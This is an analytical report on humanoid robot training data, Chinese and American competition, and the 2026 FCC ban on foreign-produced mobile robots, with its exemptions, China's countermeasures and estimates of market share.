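Generalist concentrated on the quantity of data. For *GEN-0* (2025), it gathered 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects, and was adding about 10,000 hours a week. It found that more data steadily reduced the model's errors in predicting the next movement. Better prediction does not guarantee that a robot finishes a job, so this result is weaker evidence than a test of completed tasks.

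AgiBot's *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes more than a million recordings of 217 tasks, made with about a hundred robots. Models trained on them performed 30% better on average than models trained on an earlier international collection. AgiBot's model, GO-1, completed more than 60% of attempts at complex tasks. AgiBot planned to release a successor, GO-3, in autumn 2026.

Galaxea, another Chinese company, recorded about 500 hours of data with a single type of robot in homes, shops and offices. In its 2025 paper on the G0 model, it found that training on this data was critical to good performance, while data from many other types of robot helped less. This favours companies with many identical machines. Galaxea shipped only about 260 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures reported by Yeniçağ.

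RoboChallenge, run by the Chinese company Dexmal and the American AI platform Hugging Face, allows a more direct comparison. Developers submit models to control the same set of real robot arms in 30 tabletop tasks, with ten attempts at each. In January 2026 a model from China's Spirit AI succeeded in 151 of 300 attempts (50.3%) and π0.5 in 128 (42.7%). If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The organisers had also adapted π0.5 to the tasks, and Physical Intelligence might have got better results from it by doing this itself.

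These results show Chinese developers competing closely with American ones but don't establish a lead for either country. Chan reports that the United States is ahead in robot "brains" by some measures, while China leads in production and in gathering data. Several developers, including Physical Intelligence, AgiBot, Galaxea and Spirit AI, publish their models for anyone to use. Companies in either country can therefore build on their rivals' work, which makes a software lead harder to keep.

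### Do more robots lead to better models?

The argument for a Chinese data advantage is that robots in use record what they see and do, developers train better models on the recordings, and the improved robots sell in larger numbers and record still more. Musk has made a similar argument about Tesla, telling investors that it learns to automate driving from millions of customers' cars but has no comparable fleet of robots. To make up for this, Tesla will have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks and record the results at its Optimus Academy, according to Teslarati.

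Analysts expect this cycle to decide who leads the industry. IDC sees competition moving from hardware towards AI models and the data that robots send back, according to 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%*. Counterpoint expects makers to compete on how quickly they turn experience at customers' sites into better models.

Many of the robots shipped so far do little worth recording, which weakens the argument. About 7,600 of the humanoids shipped in the first half went to entertainment, according to Counterpoint. A dancing robot repeats a planned routine, and developers can already teach balance and walking in simulation. The robot's recordings may help engineers find worn joints, but they contain almost nothing about handling objects. Another 4,300 robots went to service and guidance, where many mainly talk, point and walk.

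Research robots may record more useful movements, but their makers may not benefit. A laboratory that buys a Unitree G1 is not generally obliged to send its data to Unitree. It may keep the recordings or publish them for everyone, including Unitree's American rivals.

Even after these deductions, China has far more robots that could produce useful data. Subtracting the robots used for entertainment and guidance from Counterpoint's total leaves about 10,000 for data production, research, factories and warehouses. Almost all of these are Chinese-made, and they outnumber Figure's fleet by more than 13 to 1.

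A lack of trained operators and varied tasks seems to limit China's data collection more than a lack of robots. Four hundred robots recording five hours a day, five days a week, would match the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist reported in 2025. China has enough robots to do this many times over, but IDC's estimate of its recorded data was small for the number of robots. Frost & Sullivan also found that the data-collection market was roughly flat in early 2026 while total humanoid sales rose sharply, 世界新聞網 reports. Eric Guo, who runs the Chinese company AI² Robotics, told Chan that gathering data from enough different public and private settings could take years.

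A company also doesn't need humanoids to record people's movements. Generalist collected data in homes, warehouses and workplaces with thousands of recording devices as well as robots. If models can learn well from cheap recording devices, a large robot fleet becomes less of an advantage. Galaxea's result is evidence against relying on these devices alone, since its model needed data from the same robot that would do the work.

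Robots that already do paid work are probably the most valuable source of training data, because they meet unplanned situations and their mistakes are easy to identify. The *π\*0.6* results support this. Galbot's pharmacy robots and AgiBot's production-line robots fit this description much better than robots that perform for audiences, and they give Chinese makers a head start while American factory fleets remain small. The value of that head start depends on how often the robots fail, who corrects them and whether the maker can use the recordings. Neither company publishes those details.

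## The US ban on new foreign robot models

The United States closed its market to most new foreign-made mobile robots on 28 July 2026. The rule came too late to affect SAG's 97% figure, which covers January to June, but it now restricts what Chinese makers can sell in America. It also affects makers in allied countries and some in the United States.

### How a radio rule became an import ban

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. The FCC keeps the Covered List, a register of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. It cannot authorise new equipment on the list, and every applicant must certify that its device is not on it.

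On 27 July, a group of government agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a national security determination about "advanced robotic devices". The next day, the FCC added foreign-produced devices of this kind to the list. In its notice, DA 26-786, the FCC (2026) concluded that a 2019 law required it to list them once it had received the determination, so the security judgement was the agencies' rather than its own.

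The Covered List used to consist mainly of named companies, such as Huawei, but since December 2025 the FCC has also listed whole categories of foreign-made products. It added drones first, then consumer routers in March 2026, and power inverters on the same day as robots. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) contrasts the robot listing, which applies to every foreign country and took effect at once, with an earlier US rule on internet-connected cars, which applied to links with China or Russia and was phased in by model year.

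### Which robots the ban covers

A robot falls under the ban if it meets all the conditions in the determination, which Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* quotes in full:

- It moves on the ground and operates at a distance from the person in charge of it.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings.
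- It has a wired or wireless network link of at least 200 kilobits per second, which is slow by modern standards.
- Software on the robot or elsewhere controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation.

Almost any humanoid meets these conditions, whether it has legs or wheels. Some very small educational robots may be light enough to escape.

The agencies excluded connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles and medical devices from the ban. They also excluded robots fixed in one place, including the arms that many factories already use. The ban therefore does not cover a Chinese or Japanese arm bolted to the floor, but it could cover a similar arm on a self-driving base.

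The remaining condition is that the robot is "foreign-produced", meaning that it fails a test borrowed from the rules on government purchasing. To pass, a robot must be made in the United States and have enough American parts:

domestic content = cost of US-made components ÷ cost of all components

Domestic content must exceed 65% for robots delivered through 2028 and 75% from 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* gives 70% for 2029, but Sidley and Mondaq give 75%.

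This test could be hard for American humanoid makers to pass. McKinsey estimates that actuators make up at least 40% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so if a company assembled a robot in Texas with imported actuators, American parts could make up no more than 60% of that cost, even if every other part was American. Tesla uses Chinese parts in Optimus, so its choice of suppliers could determine whether new models need an exemption. Apptronik plans to build its Apollo robot in Texas and Mexico, and any made in Mexico would count as foreign regardless of its parts.

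Imported parts are still legal on their own. The agencies listed drone components separately, but not robot components, so an American company can use a Chinese actuator in a robot as long as foreign parts don't make up too much of the robot's cost. The rule also doesn't depend on where a robot is designed, so a Chinese design would pass if an American factory built it mostly from American parts.

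### The Unitree G1 and its successor

If the FCC authorised Unitree's G1 before 28 July, shops can still import and sell it and owners can still use it, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Unitree can also keep making it.

Updating the G1 would be harder. FCC rules adopted in 2025 bar changes to listed equipment, so an older robot could not have received even a minor security fix without special permission. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows, until at least 1 January 2029, software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers. It is less clear whether the waiver covers an update that only teaches a robot a new skill.

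The waiver doesn't cover hardware. If Unitree improved the G1's motors or cooling again, it would probably need a separate waiver to sell the new version in the United States. American buyers could be left with an older version than customers elsewhere.

Suppose Unitree launches a successor, built in Hangzhou, that walks, weighs far more than 4.4 pounds, and has cameras, Wi-Fi and control software. Because the robot is made outside the United States, the cost of its parts makes no difference. Unitree could not truthfully certify that it is not covered, so the FCC could not authorise it. The same applies to a new variant of the G1, because each new model or variant needs its own authorisation (Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026).

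Unitree could not avoid the ban just by moving final assembly to America, because most of its parts come from Chinese suppliers and would still count as foreign. It would have to replace much of the supply chain that makes its robots cheap.

The other route is a Conditional Approval from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Unitree would have to disclose its ownership, parts and suppliers, and submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. A company officer must certify the application, and the company then reports on its progress every quarter. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

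The FCC could still ban robots it has already approved, including the G1. It is considering permanent rules for older models of listed equipment. It has also proposed banning foreign-made drones that it had already approved, according to Reason's *FCC Bans Foreign-Made Robots, Including Roombas* (2026).

### The security concerns

The agencies gave two main reasons for the ban. They said that relying on foreign robots creates a supply chain weakness that could disrupt the American economy and national security. They also said that networked robots collect data useful for spying and that an attacker could take control of them remotely.

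They supported the second reason with past incidents, which National Law Review summarises. In early 2026, researchers found a flaw that exposed camera images, audio and home maps from thousands of household robots. A flaw made public in September 2025 reportedly affected Unitree robots and could have let an attacker control one and then reach others nearby. In April 2025, a report described a possible built-in means of remote access in foreign-made robot dogs.

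These cases show that robots already on sale had serious security flaws. They are weaker evidence of deliberate spying, because poor security can cause the same flaws without any government's involvement. The risk from humanoids could still grow as they become more capable, since a machine that can walk through a factory and handle objects could do more damage under someone else's control than a robot vacuum.

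The ban will affect these risks gradually, because Americans can keep using the robots they own and buying authorised models, including any with undiscovered flaws. The FCC's rule also does not cover federal government purchases, although other procurement laws may restrict them.

### Objections

Critics object that the government is judging robots by their origin rather than their security. Sean Hollister of The Verge, quoted by Reason, wrote that the waiver form has questions about where companies design, make and test their robots but none about security. Sidley's account partly supports this. The form covers the origin of a robot's design and software, which has some bearing on security, but much of it concerns suppliers and investment in America. The Department of War may still examine security when it reviews an application.

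The agencies' test fits their concern about dependence on foreign suppliers better than their concern about security. Buying from American factories does reduce that dependence. But an American-made robot with enough domestic parts is allowed even if its security is poor, while a well-protected robot from Sweden or South Korea needs an exemption.

Makers in allied countries have particular reason to complain. Morrison Foerster says the rule's text is neutral between countries but is widely understood to target China. Conventus Law warns that companies designing or making equipment in allied countries can expect scrutiny too. Like Unitree, a German company would be banned from selling new models in the US if it built them in Germany, even if it used only German and American parts. A narrower rule could have named Chinese companies or required a link to China, as the connected-car rule did.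 The government may have wanted to stop Chinese makers from moving production to a third country, but the broad rule also presses allies to build factories in America.

American laboratories depend on cheap Chinese robots for research, and the leading makers elsewhere sell nothing comparable. Laboratories can still buy authorised models, so research can continue, but they may miss out on better hands, joints and sensors in later models.

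Another FCC proposal could make this worse. The FCC lets companies import limited numbers of unauthorised devices for research and development. In July it proposed cutting the allowance for foreign-made robots from 4,000 units to 40, according to National Law Review. If the limit applied to each importer, 40 would be enough for most laboratories but too few for a distributor supplying many of them. The allowance may not help universities if it covers only the development of new products.

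The ban also covers many products that few people think of as advanced robots, including vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. This matters to Chinese humanoid makers mainly because it gives other industries a reason to oppose the rule.

### Exemptions and further US measures

The first two robot exemptions went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawnmowers, on 9 September and to ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots, on 18 September. The exemptions have no end date, but each company must keep to its plan for American production, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*.

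Five more companies had received approval by late October. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists four from the United States and one from South Korea, with products that include a floor cleaner and vehicles that carry goods. None of the seven approved companies was based in China, and four were American, which suggests that the parts test is an obstacle for domestic companies too.

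Dreid (2026), in *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans*, reported another round of exemptions in November. By 25 November, the FCC had counted 71 approved companies across all the categories it had listed by place of production. According to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026), these companies had promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 American jobs, and approval took 24 days on average. The promises cover drones, routers and inverters as well as robots, so they are weak evidence about humanoid production, but they do show that the government is using access to its market to attract factories.

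In early November the FCC also granted its first waiver for a hardware change to a robot authorised before the ban, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports a waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots, so the robot was probably one of those. Unitree cannot count on similar treatment, because keeping a chip company's factories running is a stronger reason for a waiver than putting a better motor in a toy.

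Since 13 October, the FCC has also refused to authorise some devices containing chips or similar components from companies named on the Covered List, wherever the device is made. It has blocked two products with components from Huawei's chip subsidiary. A robot maker could therefore pass the 65% test and still be refused authorisation because of one component.

On 28 October President Trump ordered trade negotiations over imported robots and their parts, and said he might impose tariffs or quotas depending on the outcome. Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026) suggests that companies with an approved plan for American production could receive relief, as the government has arranged for drones. Unlike the FCC's ban, a tariff could raise the price of authorised models such as the G1 and of the Chinese parts that American makers buy.

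No company appears to have challenged the robot listing in court by early December. Quick exemptions may have reduced the incentive to sue, at least for companies outside China.

### China's response

China's commerce ministry demanded on 30 July that the United States withdraw the robot and inverter listings. It accused the US government of discriminating against Chinese products and defining national security too broadly, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026).

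China introduced countermeasures on 5 August. Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026) lists stricter reviews of drone-related exports to the United States and a security investigation into imported printers and copiers that run foreign software. China also suspended factory inspections by American certification bodies and penalised Compliance Testing, an American company that it accused of helping the FCC. It penalised six other organisations over a separate dispute about Xinjiang, so the package was not a response to the robot rule alone.

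The ministry called its measures "generally restrained" and threatened more if the United States added restrictions, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). None of the announced measures targeted humanoid joints or the magnets inside them. American robot makers depend heavily on China for both, so Beijing held back its strongest form of pressure.

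### What the ban could do to China's share

Even a complete loss of exports would hardly change China's share of world shipments. On SAG's figures, out of every 100 humanoids shipped, Chinese makers sold about 85 at home and 12 abroad, and makers elsewhere shipped the other three. If the 12 exports disappeared and nobody replaced them, 88 robots would remain:

85 ÷ (85 + 3) = 96.6%

On IDC's figures, China's share is 77.9 ÷ (77.9 + 5), or 94.0%. The share falls only slightly because the lost exports reduce the world total as well as China's shipments.

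These results assume that Chinese customers bought only Chinese robots, that the published minimum shares are exact, and that sales inside China stay the same. The most important assumption is that nobody replaces the exports. If foreign makers replaced all of them, China's share would fall to 85% on SAG's figures and 77.9% on IDC's.

A US ban would affect only some of those exports. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance estimated that North America took 30% of exports in 2025. At that share, it would have bought about 700 robots in the first half of 2026 on SAG's figures, or about 1,300 on IDC's. Both numbers are probably too high for the United States alone, since they include Canada and Mexico.

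| Case | China's share, SAG | China's share, IDC |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| North American sales lost, none replaced | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| North American sales lost, all replaced by other makers | 93.4% | 89.9% |
| All exports lost, none replaced | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| All exports lost, all replaced by other makers | 85.0% | 77.9% |

Even if makers outside China had sold all their humanoids in North America, Chinese makers would still have supplied about half of that market. If the ban ended those sales, American buyers would lose a large share of the robots available to them, but China's world share would fall by only a fraction of a percentage point.

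The change will probably be slower than these calculations suggest, because authorised models can stay on sale. But sales can still fall sharply, as they did for drones. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States dropped by 60 to 70% in a year after the FCC listed DJI, China's leading drone maker, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. At the 2026 level of sales, a similar fall in humanoids would mean roughly 400 to 900 fewer robots sold in North America each half-year. This is only a rough estimate, because other trade restrictions may have contributed to the fall in drone exports.

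Individual makers could lose more than one would expect from China's overall share. If North America accounted for 30% of Unitree's foreign revenue in 2025, it accounted for about 13% of the company's total revenue, which includes robot dogs, also covered by the ban. Unitree's revenue still grew fast in the third quarter, even though the rule was in effect for most of it. The ban could affect sales more once Unitree has new models, because American customers will only be able to buy the old ones.

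American makers are not yet ready to replace those sales. A university that wanted a G1 is unlikely to buy one of Agility's warehouse robots instead, at more than ten times the price. A protected home market could encourage an American company to develop a small research robot, but the company couldn't rely too heavily on the Chinese parts that make the G1 cheap.
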